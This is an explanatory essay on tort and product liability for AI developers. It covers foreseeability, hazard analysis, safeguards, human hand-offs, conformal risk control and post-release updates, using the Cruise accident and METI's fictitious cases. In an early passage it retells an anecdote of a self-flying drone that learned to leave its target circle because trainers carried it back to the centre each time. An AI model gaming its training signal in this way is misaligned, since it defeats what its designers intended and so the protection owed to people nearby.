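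Even so, Selbst expects many injured people to lose their negligence claims. A doctor who cannot tell which of a tool's recommendations are wrong cannot avoid the bad ones by being more careful. If it was reasonable to use the tool, a court has to hold the doctor liable either for all of its undetectable errors or for none, and Selbst thinks it will probably choose none.

This reasoning about users does not transfer well to developers. The doctor has to judge one recommendation on the spot, while the developer may have months to study thousands of cases with known answers. Selbst accepts that cataloguing an AI's errors may reveal patterns in those that seemed mysterious, and that courts can then include these patterns in the standard of care. Anyone can tell that a robot has crossed on red, and Selbst points out that errors are much easier to recognise when an AI copies a human ability, such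 as seeing, than when it looks for patterns beyond human understanding.

Some unexpected outputs matter only when no person is involved. Selbst retells a story from Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey about a drone that was supposed to learn to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, its trainers switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned to leave. A person flying the drone with a joystick would have ignored an instruction to leave the circle, but a drone flying itself carries it out.

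Ryan Calo, another law professor, imagines a hybrid car with software free to experiment with fuel efficiency. It runs the engine overnight in a garage to charge the battery, and the carbon monoxide kills the household. The designers say they never foresaw this. Selbst considers the scenario unrealistic because the software in cars only drives. But people have died this way after leaving keyless cars running in their garages. Designers who let software start the engine of an empty car should consider where the car might be parked.

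### Dangerous uses by other people

A developer may also have to foresee what other people will do with its system. English law does not usually hold one person liable for another's misconduct, but it can if the defendant created the "source of danger". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "not impossible" for this to apply to AI if the developer released a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that its misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. The Taskforce expects such cases to be rare, and thinks that the more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be.

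A&O Shearman doubts the Taskforce's comparison with knife manufacturers, because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. It also mentions *Begum v Maran* (2021), about a ship sold for scrap when it was likely to end up in Bangladesh's dangerous shipbreaking yards. The Court of Appeal thought it at least arguable that the defendant owed a duty to people working there. However, English courts are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indefinite class of people.

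The developer of a delivery robot can foresee harmful outputs more easily than the developer of a general-purpose model, because the robot has fewer uses. Most of the likely misuse is not criminal. A careful developer should expect that children will try to ride on the robot, that a shop will overload it, and that a business user will send it into a district where the developer never tested it.

### Three ways to look for hazards

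Safety engineers have methods for finding dangers before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a developer is building a delivery robot that crosses roads. A camera sends images to a model trained to read traffic signals, a planner decides when to cross, motors move the robot, and a remote operator can stop it.

In failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military introduced in the 1940s, engineers list how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. They then score the severity of the effect, the frequency of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it in time, usually from 1 to 10. In the traditional version, they multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

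| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | Robot sees no signal and waits | 3 | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Signal reader | Takes red for green | Robot enters traffic | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Motor | Cuts out during a crossing | Robot blocks a lane | 7 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| Remote link | Drops out | Operator cannot stop the robot | 6 | 5 | 2 | 60 |

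The team would start with the signal reader. But the method covers one part at a time, so it can miss accidents in which every part works as intended. A slow robot might correctly detect a green light, set off, and still be in the road when the traffic starts. The scores can also mislead, because a deadly failure scored 10, 2 and 2 has the same product, 40, as a nuisance scored 2, 4 and 5.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from decisions instead of parts. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018) as a process of four steps:

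1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury, and the hazardous condition is the robot being in the road when traffic has the right of way.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each action. The planner commands the motors, the operator can overrule the planner, and the company's staff choose the routes.
3. For each command, work out when it would be unsafe.
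4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

The third step uses four standard prompts. For the command to move across the road, they might produce these results:

| Prompt | Unsafe result |
|---|---|
| The command is missing | The robot waits in the road after an obstacle has cleared |
| The command causes danger | The robot starts on red |
| The timing or order is wrong | The robot starts in the last second of green |
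| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The robot stops short of the kerb, or keeps going as an ambulance approaches |

In the fourth step, the team might find that the robot could start on red because it misread the signal, looked at the signal for a different crossing, or obeyed an operator who was watching delayed video. STPA therefore identifies the danger from the slow robot, which the first method missed, and covers the people who run the system. But it does not show how likely each danger is, and it depends on the team's imagination, because it is easier to write down that the signal reader might mistake something else for a green light than to think of a specific example, such as an illuminated advertisement.

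ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with systems that cause harm without being broken, because their design cannot cope with a situation or because people misuse them in foreseeable ways. A pavement robot may fall outside its scope, but its developer can borrow the method. Engineers sort situations into four groups:

| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
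|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A tested signal on a clear day | An unusual paving pattern that has no effect on the robot |
| Hazardous | Low sun behind a signal, which caused errors in testing | A lit advertisement that the reader takes for a green light |

The team then tries to shrink both hazardous groups by fixing the dangers it knows about and searching for others through analysis, simulation and driving. The standard doesn't cover broken hardware or hacking, which are covered by other standards. Its main weakness is that nobody can list the unknown dangers, so the team cannot easily tell when it has searched enough.

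The developer can at least estimate how often something new will turn up. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple rule for this, now known as the Good–Turing estimate. If *N* is the number of observations and *n*₁ the number of kinds that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

*n*₁/*N*.

Suppose the team records the most unusual feature of each of 10,000 crossings, and 40 kinds of feature appear only once. About 40 in 10,000 future crossings, or one in 250, will have a kind of feature the team has not recorded. A fleet making 5,000 crossings a day would meet about 20 of these new features a day. Most would be harmless, but the developer can foresee that they will occur and can make the robot cautious when it meets one. The estimate assumes that future crossings resemble past ones, so it fails if the robots move to another city.

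Records of this work can help or hurt a developer's defence. If a team recorded that the system might mistake red for green, gave that error the highest score and did nothing about it, the team can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the error.

### The Cruise accident

Cruise's accident in San Francisco in October 2023 is a good test of these methods because the driverless car's most harmful decision came after the first impact, when it tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

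Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse what the car had done. They reported in January 2024 that the car had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. It therefore pulled over instead of staying where it was, and reached nearly eight miles an hour while dragging the pedestrian. One of its cameras still showed her feet and lower legs, but the software did not keep track of her. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

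The developers only had to foresee that someone might be under the car after a collision and that moving the car would then injure them further. Pedestrians have ended up under cars for as long as there have been cars. Cruise could have argued that this sequence of events was too strange to foresee, since few engineers would have predicted that another driver would throw a pedestrian in front of the car at that moment, but the developers did not need to predict how the person would get there.

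The hazard-analysis methods would probably have found this danger. A failure mode analysis covers the ways the collision detector could fail, and mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact is an obvious one. In STPA, pulling over is a command, and the prompts lead the team to ask when giving it would be dangerous. Cruise had already recognised that the right response depends on the type of collision, but it also needed to ask what would happen if the car got the type wrong.

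Cruise estimated in its recall report to the federal regulator that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen only once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 recalled cars drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have had between about five such collisions a year and one every two years. The developer of a fleet should therefore have expected this situation, even though a person could drive for a lifetime without meeting it.

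Even if the harm was foreseeable, a court would also have had to weigh the danger of pulling over against the danger of staying in the lane before finding Cruise careless, and to judge the company by what it knew or should have known before the accident. Cruise settled with the pedestrian, so no court decided the question. On the public evidence, its argument that it could not have foreseen the harm would have been weak, especially since it corrected the software within weeks.

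### A bias that appeared after release

Sometimes the danger arises only after the developer releases the AI. In one of METI's fictitious cases, a company develops an AI that scores people applying to rent homes, and a nationwide landlord uses it. The company trains the AI on ordinary factors such as address, occupation, income and payment history, and leaves out religion and beliefs. The company's fairness tests find no problem, and the landlord asks the company to keep checking for bias.

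Later, a large community with shared political beliefs about work settles in one area. Its members change jobs often. The AI, which is still learning, starts to treat living in that area as a risk in itself and rejects many of the community's members. When the companies discover this through their joint monitoring, they have people screen applications from that area instead.

METI thinks neither company was negligent at the start, because this bias was extremely difficult to foresee. Either could become negligent once the bias was objectively recognisable. That point may come earlier for the developer, which has more expertise in detecting and analysing bias. The developer may also be negligent if it did no monitoring at all. An applicant would still have to show that the rejection infringed their rights. Landlords commonly consider employment, so METI thinks a rejection based on it is easier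 to justify than one based on a factor of little relevance.

The developer can also recognise a bias that no single landlord could be sure of, because it has more data. Suppose that the AI normally rejects 20% of applicants but now rejects half of those from one area. A landlord who has had eight applicants from there sees four rejections. Chance alone would produce at least that many about 6% of the time, so a landlord who compares a hundred areas would expect to find several that look this bad by accident. If the developer serves ten such landlords, it sees 40 rejections among 80 applicants. Chance alone would produce at least that many less than once in a million times.

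METI's view that the bias was unforeseeable at the start depends on how specifically one describes the bias. Nobody could have predicted that this particular community would form. But neighbourhoods change, and METI warns that neutral factors can act as substitutes for sensitive ones. A developer can therefore foresee that an AI which keeps learning from addresses may come to discriminate against a group whose members live in the same area. METI's conclusion seems fair because the companies had arranged to monitor the AI for bias. It would be much less convincing if they had let the AI keep learning without such monitoring.

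### Learning from earlier accidents and complaints

The law also judges developers by what they should have known. A careful developer reads about other companies' accidents, so each published accident makes the next easier to foresee.

After Cruise's recall, any company with driverless cars had reason to check what its cars would do if a person were underneath. The Tallinn accident gives makers of delivery robots a similar reason to test their signal readers near lit advertisements. Information about such incidents is often easy to find. The American road-safety regulator publishes many details of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies report to it, and the AI Incident Database collects reports about other kinds of AI.

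An earlier incident is a useful warning only if it has something in common with the later one. In METI's bag-inspection case, customers complained for three years about scraps of paper and fabric before the AI missed a blade. X-rays show paper and fabric poorly, so the AI could have missed the scraps for reasons unrelated to metal. But if the developer had investigated and found that many of the scraps lay behind components of the bags, it would have learned about the weakness that later made the AI miss the blade. The developer therefore has to look for the causes of complaints as well as count them. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* makes the reason for an AI's failure central to liability, which would require developers to pay more attention to the provenance of their workflows.

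Complaints sent to the developer are especially strong evidence because they can show what it knew. A company with millions of users cannot investigate every message at once, but it can start with those that describe injuries or near misses. If courts counted only the complaints a company had read, companies would have an incentive not to read them. METI's view that a developer may be negligent if it does no monitoring removes much of that incentive.

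## Safeguards for the errors that remain

However thoroughly a developer searches for dangers, its AI will still produce some undesirable outputs. METI therefore asks whether the developer expected such outputs and considered reasonable safeguards against them. One example is a scanner that stops a robot when anything comes too close, regardless of how the robot's AI has classified the object.

### Remove the danger, guard against it, then warn

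The international standard ISO 12100 sets the order in which machine designers choose protective measures. They first try to remove the hazard through the design itself, then put guards or protective devices between people and any hazard that is left, and only then warn users about the remaining risk. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which Certifico reproduces, requires manufacturers to take the same steps "in the order given".

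The order reflects how much each measure depends on other things going right. A machine that moves slowly is less dangerous even if nobody does anything. A guard protects people until it breaks, and a warning protects them only if they read it, remember it and act on it.

METI's warehouse robot shows what the first step can achieve. It weighs 300 kilograms, carries up to 500 more, and travels at up to 1.2 metres a second, about walking pace. Fully loaded and at top speed, it has 576 joules of kinetic energy (½*mv*², where *m* is mass and *v* is speed), as much as an 80-kilogram person running at nearly 14 kilometres an hour. Halving the speed reduces this to 144 joules.

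A slower robot also stops sooner. If *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the rate at which they slow the robot, the stopping distance is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared (both assumed here), the robot needs 1.08 metres to stop from top speed, but only 0.36 metres from half speed. A slower robot carries less in a shift, but the manufacturer can limit this loss by reducing the speed only where people walk, and the warehouse can keep people out of some aisles.

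The robot has a protective stop for the remaining danger. Its sensors monitor a zone whose length depends on the robot's speed and stopping distance, and the robot brakes when something enters the zone. The manufacturer then has to explain what the sensors can detect, how far the robot travels before it stops, and when someone should press the emergency button. METI wants these explanations in terms that warehouse staff can use, such as how close an obstacle has to be before the robot stops.

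### What a warning can do

When nobody reviews an AI's outputs, a warning can only help people improve the conditions in which the AI operates. If the manufacturer warns that its image recognition has trouble with unusual outlines, the warehouse can halt the robots while someone carries a ladder around. But the warning won't help anyone catch an image that the AI misreads during normal operation. A warning also costs the developer almost nothing, so if it excused developers from adding a safeguard, few would pay for one.

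Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, according to Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards*. The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2026).

METI gives warnings more weight. It thinks a clear warning can count against finding a design defect if the warning helped the user avoid the accident. This is reasonable for a warehouse company, which controls the floor, trains the workers and must assess the risks before it brings in robots. It would be much less reasonable for a delivery robot, because nobody trains the pedestrians it passes. METI accepts that a robot in an open space may have to meet a more general level of safety, since it will encounter children and elderly people.

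### Three collisions in a warehouse

In METI's example, a logistics company buys several of these robots to move pallets alongside its workers. Besides the protective stop, each robot has a 3D camera and an image-recognition AI, which slow it down early when a person approaches from the side. After a long period of safe operation, a robot hits a worker. METI gives three versions of the accident.

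METI's main test for a design defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident, given the site and the robot's weight, speed and stopping distance. METI considers a wider range of alternatives when the danger arises in ordinary use, but it also expects some protection against foreseeable misuse. It is reluctant to call an alternative reasonable if it would have cost far more than the design the buyer agreed to after assessing the buyer's own risks.

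In the first version, a worker walks into the robot's path from the right. A software bug makes the robot calculate too short a stopping distance under certain conditions, so it brakes too late. (METI deals separately with the same bug arriving in a later update.) Suppose the software assumes that a fully loaded robot's brakes are twice as strong as they are. The robot then allows 0.72 metres to stop instead of 1.08, and hits a person 0.72 metres away at about 0.85 metres a second, 70% of its top speed.

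METI thinks a court would probably find a design defect here. A design without the bug was possible, and the warehouse company could hardly have prepared for the failure of such a basic function. For the same reason, METI does not think the company breached its own duty to keep its workers safe.

In hindsight, a version without the bug is always a possible alternative, so this reasoning could turn every bug into a defect. METI avoids that result by accepting that complex software always has some bugs and treating the failure of an important safety function as the typical case of a defect. In a negligence claim, a more useful question would be whether the developer could have limited the bug's effect. For example, the robot could compare the distance it needed for each stop with the distance it had calculated, and slow down if it kept overshooting.

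In the second version, the company neglects to clean the robot, although the manufacturer had explained the risk and how to maintain the sensors. Dirt makes the sensors less sensitive, and the robot reacts too late to a worker who has not noticed it. METI regards this neglect as reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it expects the manufacturer to provide some fail-safe, such as a system that detects the loss of sensitivity and alerts the user. If the robot has one, METI thinks a court is unlikely to require a further measure such as extra sensors, and the company may be liable for failing to protect its employee.

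An alert may not be enough, though, because a company that ignores the cleaning schedule may also ignore the alert, and the worker who gets hurt may never see it. A robot that can measure its own loss of sensitivity can also slow down as the loss grows, which should require little more than software. METI does not go this far, but a court looking for a reasonable alternative design should consider a robot that slows down in this way.

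In the third version, a worker hurrying to fix a problem carries a large stepladder sideways on one shoulder. The AI does not recognise the outline as a person, so the robot neither gives a warning nor slows down. The worker suddenly steps inside the robot's stopping distance. The protective stop works, but too late to prevent the collision.

METI thinks a design defect is unlikely. The manufacturer still had to improve the AI as far as reasonably feasible and test it in realistic conditions, but developers find it hard to train an AI to handle unusual sights. The manufacturer had also provided the protective stop in case the AI missed someone, and explained that unusual outlines made detection less accurate. The company could have suspended the robots while the worker dealt with the problem.

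The protective stop is a good safeguard when the AI misses a person, because a laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and does not have to recognise anything. An odd outline therefore makes little difference. But the stop has to be adequate for the robot's speed when the AI detects nobody. If the manufacturer had allowed a higher speed because it relied on the AI to slow the robot near people, the AI would have been part of the safety system, and its misses would matter much more. The Machinery Regulation uses a similar test for components sold separately. Under the definition on EUR-Lex, software can be a safety component if its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function and its failure would endanger people.

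The injured worker took no part in the agreement between the manufacturer and the warehouse company on the robot's design, so giving weight to that design raises the same problem as the contract in the bag-inspection case. The worker can claim against the warehouse company as the employer, and accident insurance covers some of the losses, but neither helps a visitor. A court could respect the agreed design when dividing the cost between the two companies, but give it less weight when deciding whether the robot was safe enough for the people around it.

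### Advice to switch off a safeguard

METI's robot also has a diagnostic AI built on a language model, which tells workers through a touchscreen how to deal with faults. In a further case, the battery overheats and the robot raises an alarm that prohibits charging. The AI diagnoses a temporary fault in the temperature sensor and advises switching off the protection. A worker does so, the battery catches fire, and the fire spreads to the stored cargo.

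If the manufacturer supplied the AI as a replacement for a technician, METI would compare its advice with what an ordinary technician would have done. The AI had information about the alarm and still recommended disabling the protection, so its advice would probably fall short of that standard. If the manufacturer supplied the AI only to assist the workers, and clearly explained that the AI could be wrong, METI would not treat the bad advice as a design defect.

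In either case, METI thinks that a lack of access controls may itself be a design defect. The company's employees may not be experts in robot maintenance, and the manufacturer could have prevented them from making such a dangerous change. The company might still recover less than its full loss, because it should have trained its workers not to follow dangerous advice blindly.

The access controls matter more than the AI's accuracy here because they would have prevented this fire whatever the AI advised. Without them, the worker was able to act on the AI's mistaken diagnosis and remove the protection against the danger it had misjudged. To address this problem in physical AI and AI agents, Japan's AI Guidelines for Business call for mechanisms that incorporate human judgement and for least-privilege settings, which give each user or program only the permissions its task requires (as reported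 in the Oh-Ebashi Newsletter, 2026).

A safeguard that workers cannot switch off costs money, because some alarms are due to faulty sensors. Suppose that 99 alarms in 100 are false, and that waiting for a technician costs $500 each time. The company then spends $50,000 for each overheated battery it catches. If a warehouse fire costs $1 million, the safeguard is still worth the money. The expense would also give the manufacturer a good reason to fit a better temperature sensor.

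### Passing doubtful cases to a person

A developer can also prevent some errors from taking effect by having the AI hand off doubtful cases to a person. Researchers often trace the theory to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 how to balance the cost of mistakes against the cost of declining to decide, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *h* the cost of a hand-off. If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*L*. It should therefore hand off the case when

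(1 − *p*)*L* > *h*, or *p* < 1 − *h*/*L*.

Suppose a delivery robot can ask a remote operator before it leaves the kerb. A wrong crossing costs $2,000 on average, mostly because a few injure someone. The operator needs half a minute, which costs 20 cents, and misjudges one crossing in 200, which adds $10 in expected harm. A hand-off therefore costs $10.20, almost all of it from the operator's mistakes, and the robot should ask whenever it is less than about 99.5% sure that crossing is safe.

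The developer sets a confidence threshold and measures how many cases the AI then handles alone and how many of those it gets wrong. The table shows an invented test on 10,000 crossings for which the developer knows the right answer. The operator again misjudges one in 200.

| Confidence the robot needs to decide alone | Crossings it decides | Its errors | Error rate among them | Operator's errors | All errors |
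|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 0 | 100 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 27 | 0.30% | 5 | 32 |
| 99% | 8,000 | 8 | 0.10% | 10 | 18 |
| 99.9% | 6,000 | 3 | 0.05% | 20 | 23 |

Each increase in the threshold improves the robot's own record, but total errors rise again in the last row because the operator makes more mistakes than the robot avoids. A developer that reports only the AI's error rate would choose the wrong threshold. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in businesses, avoids this mistake by evaluating human review as part of the system.

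The operator also needs enough time. At the 99% threshold, a fleet making 5,000 crossings a day would hand off 1,000 of them, which is more than eight hours of work. If most of these arrive during the evening rush, one operator will not be enough.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

The robot made eight errors when acting alone at the 99% threshold, but it might have made more on a different set of crossings. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that accounts for this.

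In this example, the developer counts every crossing that the robot decides alone and gets wrong. If there are *n* test crossings and the developer will accept such an error in a share *α* of all crossings, it chooses the lowest threshold for which

(errors + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the robot gets the next crossing wrong. With 10,000 test crossings and a target of 0.1%, the robot may make at most nine errors. The 90% threshold fails with 27 errors, and the 99% threshold passes with eight. The chance that the robot decides the next crossing alone and gets it wrong is then at most 0.1%, on average over the sets of test crossings the developer might have drawn.

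The guarantee requires that raising the threshold never adds errors, which is true here because a higher threshold only makes the robot decide alone less often. It also requires the test crossings and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. It does not require the robot's confidence figures to be accurate, or any knowledge of how the AI works.

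A small test cannot support a strict target. With 500 test crossings, the formula gives at least 1/501, or 0.2%, even if the robot made no errors. No threshold would meet the 0.1% target, so the robot would have to hand off everything. The developer needs at least 999 test crossings before the robot can decide anything alone.

The guarantee also covers errors as a share of all crossings, not of those the robot decides. A robot that decided only 1,000 of the 10,000 crossings and got nine wrong would meet the target, although it was wrong in 0.9% of its own decisions. People in the road when the robot acts alone would care about the 0.9%.

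That error rate is harder to control because it can rise with the threshold. If the robot decides 100 cases and gets two wrong, its error rate is 2%. If a higher threshold removes 50 cases that it would have got right, the rate doubles to 4%. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, therefore adds a correction. When the developer chooses the lowest threshold that meets the target in the test, the accuracy of the AI's own decisions is at least

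1 − *α* − 2 max(*α*, 1 − *α*) E[*K*]/(*n* + 1).

To find *K*, one ranks the cases by confidence, removes each in turn, and records the largest number of places by which the chosen threshold moves. E[*K*] is the average of *K*. If a single case can move the threshold a long way, the guarantee is weak. The correction can be small. In a test with 1,000 ordinary photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated it at 0.6 percentage points. Applying it raised accuracy from just below 90% to slightly above.

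### Confident errors and changed conditions

Suppose the developer now sends its robots to a district where one crossing in fifty has a lit advertisement that looks like a green light. No test crossing had one, so the guarantee does not cover these crossings. If the robots got all of them wrong, their error rate could reach about 2.1%, 21 times the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their bound weakens as real conditions move away from the test conditions. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also warns that the exchangeability assumption may fail in practice.

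The hand-off to the operator does not help if the robot is 99.9% sure that the advertisement is a green light. The blade that METI's inspection AI passed presents the same problem. Raising the confidence threshold to 99.5% would send the operator hundreds of harmless cases and still miss the dangerous ones.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found this problem in AI that classifies satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 models on images with simulated disturbances, including cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the models remained so confident that they passed on almost no cases. Two common remedies, rescaling the confidence figures and combining several models, could not make up for this. A third remedy roughly halved the calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear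 images.

Better methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a customer's message. The study set a 10% limit on errors among the cases the models answered, then changed the conditions. When the models measured confidence by their highest probability, their error rates exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. A measure that combined several signs of uncertainty reduced this to 3 to 5. Saeed and colleagues state that no method can guarantee the limit will hold under changes that nobody has seen.

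They also tried treating unfamiliar inputs more cautiously, which made little difference. Monitoring the mix of answers worked better when the change made some correct answers more common than before. In those cases, a simple statistical test on the models' answers detected 95% to 99% of the changes that the other monitors had missed. A robot's developer could use the same idea. If its robots suddenly report green far more often than usual at one junction, someone should check that junction.

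A developer can also use a fixed rule, rather than the robot's confidence, to determine when it hands over to the operator. For example, the operator could decide every crossing at a new junction until the robot's readings had matched the operator's a few hundred times, by day and by night. This takes more of the operator's time at first, but it catches errors the robot is confident about as easily as those it is unsure about, provided the operator notices them.

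### When two safeguards fail together

Developers often add a second safeguard and multiply the two failure rates. If each fails once in 100 times, both should fail together once in 10,000. The correct formula for two safeguards A and B is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails when A has failed).

Multiplying the two failure rates is right only if B is no more likely to fail when A has failed. If B fails half the time when A has failed, both fail once in 200 times, which is fifty times the rate that multiplication gives.

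Safeguards can fail together even if neither affects the other, because the same conditions can weaken both. Suppose a robot has two sensors, and the air is thick with dust 1% of the time. In clean air each sensor fails 0.5% of the time, and in dust each fails half the time. Overall, each fails about 1% of the time. But in dust both fail a quarter of the time, so overall they fail together about once in 400 times, nearly always in dust. That is 25 times the rate you would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

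This is a particular danger when one AI checks another, since both may have learned from similar data. Saeed and colleagues cite Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that models which choose among options and language models acting as judges make errors on the same items. A human reviewer's errors may also coincide with the AI's. The robot hands the remote operator the crossings with rain on the camera or low sun behind the signal, and the operator has to judge them from the same poor picture. An error rate of one in 200, measured on ordinary crossings, would then be too low an estimate.

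A developer can make safeguards more independent by using different kinds of sensor, having separate teams write the software, and giving the reviewer information that the AI did not have. METI's robot is a good example because the camera's AI has to recognise a person while the protective stop only has to detect an object, although dirt could still affect both.

The developer should also measure how the second safeguard performs in the cases where the first one failed. These cases are rare, so the evidence builds up slowly. If the protective stop works in all 30 known cases where the AI missed a person, the developer can conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of such cases, with 95% confidence by the rule of three. Staging more such cases, with dummies carrying ladders and boxes, would be a cheap way to learn more.

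### The cost of stopping too often

Safeguards can make a robot safer but less useful, so a court also has to consider how much they interfere with its work. METI counts a product's usefulness as a factor in deciding whether it is defective. It notes that a robot with too many redundant sensors may stop so often that it can no longer do its job smoothly.

Suppose a warehouse could lengthen its robots' stopping zones by half a metre. This would prevent one collision every two years, each causing $50,000 of harm on average, but would keep the robots idle for an extra 300 hours a year, at a cost of $30 an hour. The company would pay $9,000 a year to prevent $25,000 of harm, so it should make the change. Another half metre might prevent one collision in fifty years but add 1,500 idle hours a year. That would cost $45,000 a year to prevent $1,000 of harm, which even the strict British test of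 gross disproportion would not require.

Needless stops can also make a site less safe. Workers who find a robot blocking the aisle every few minutes will look for a way to switch off its sensors, and a manager may bring back forklifts, which can be more dangerous. Workers may also get used to stepping in front of robots because they always stop, and then step in front of a forklift. A developer should record false stops as carefully as failures to detect people, and treat frequent attempts to override a safeguard as a sign that its design is flawed.

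The safest response also depends on where the machine is. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse aisle, but a delivery robot that becomes uncertain halfway across a road may be safer continuing to the kerb. Where there is room, slowing down is often a good compromise. With the figures used earlier, a warehouse robot that drops to half speed when its camera picks up something unclear needs only a third of the distance to stop, and loses a few seconds instead of blocking the aisle.

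## Updates after release

An AI and its safeguards are designed for the conditions the developer knows about, and those conditions change after release. For example, a contractor may start inspecting bags with metallic linings, or a city may redesign its road signs. The AI can then become less accurate even though its software hasn't changed. Engineers call this drift. Long use also reveals faults that testing missed. The developer can correct these with an update, but it may introduce new ones.

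METI extends the duty of care in design beyond delivery. A developer can breach it by not monitoring the AI, by leaving a known fault uncorrected, or by issuing a harmful update, and each failure calls for different evidence. If nobody monitored the AI, the victim has to show what monitoring would have revealed. If the developer knew about the fault, the dispute is about how soon it could have acted. If an update caused harm, the dispute is about how the developer tested the new version. METI adds in a footnote that a manufacturer may face a negligence claim if technological progress makes an update necessary and it fails to supply one.

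### Monitoring when nobody checks the output

When people review an AI's output, they notice if it gets worse. Without review, the developer has to look for errors deliberately, and random checks may find almost none. In the earlier invented example, a contractor's AI checks a million bags a year and misses 2 of the 100 that contain metal. If the contractor reopened one in every hundred bags that the AI passed, it would find one with metal in it about once in fifty years.

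Planting known cases works much better. Suppose the contractor slips ten bags with hidden metal into the line every day, or about 300 a month. The AI would miss about 6 of them at 98% detection and about 15 at 95%. An alarm set at 12 misses a month would go off by mistake about once in four years, and would detect a fall to 95% within the first month about four times in five.

Planted bags test only for weaknesses that someone has anticipated, so the developer also needs indirect signs, such as a rise in complaints or in the number of images the AI refers to people. Customers have much of this information. METI's definition of a business user includes telling the provider about changes in the AI's surroundings, and a developer would be wise to require this in the contract.

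### The bug that came with an update

In METI's case (b), an update after delivery makes the warehouse robot calculate too short a stopping distance under certain conditions, and it hits a worker it would otherwise have avoided. METI thinks a court would probably find a design defect if the robot had been delivered with the same bug. But Japanese law judges whether a product is defective as of the time of delivery, and this robot had no bug then.

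The worker can still sue the manufacturer for negligence. Japanese lawyers writing in Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) see "little doubt" that the manufacturer may be liable on that basis. The worker would have to prove what the manufacturer should have foreseen and done. If the bug appeared whenever the robot carried a full load, one braking test with a fully loaded robot would have exposed it. But the worker may not know that an update caused the accident, because the manufacturer and the warehouse company hold the records. A product liability claim would be easier, partly because a court can sometimes presume a defect from the circumstances.

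METI's study group disagreed about whether that claim is available. Some members held that delivery happens once, as elsewhere in the Civil Code, so a bug from an update counts only if the robot already had a fault at delivery that made an update necessary. Others thought that if everyone expects updates when the robot is sold, a court may consider the effects of every update up to the last one. The manufacturer issues the updates, and each one in effect delivers a new set of instructions for the robot's behaviour.

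Under the narrower view, the injured worker could claim without proving negligence if the manufacturer sent the update to cure a dangerous fault, but not if it sent the update only to make the robot faster. This is odd, because the manufacturer had less reason to take the risk when it only wanted more speed. The broader view avoids this result but stretches the word "delivery". It still seems the better reading for case (b), because the manufacturer chose when to issue the update and what to put in it, and the worker had no say in either.

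A third suggestion in the study group was to treat delivery as continuous for as long as the customer uses the robot. This would also help people injured because the manufacturer never issued an update. If accident statistics showed that the robots had become unsafe and the manufacturer did nothing, the robots would be defective, and the victim would not have to prove negligence. In return, a manufacturer that kept its software up to date could rely on the defence that nobody could yet have recognised the danger. The suggestion leaves open how long a manufacturer has to support an old robot. A court could start with the support period the manufacturer promised, though the promise would not bind an injured visitor.

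### English and European rules on updates

According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that under English law, a developer may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already sent out updates to deal with risks of harm. The Taskforce relies on *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which a company said that thieves had taken its cryptocurrency. The Court of Appeal held it arguable that the developers of the underlying software owed duties to the cryptocurrency's owners, because the developers controlled the software and actively corrected its bugs. The case is fairly weak support for the Taskforce's view, because the court decided only that the claim could proceed, and the claim concerned fiduciary duties, which require loyalty, rather than a duty of care, which requires reasonable caution.

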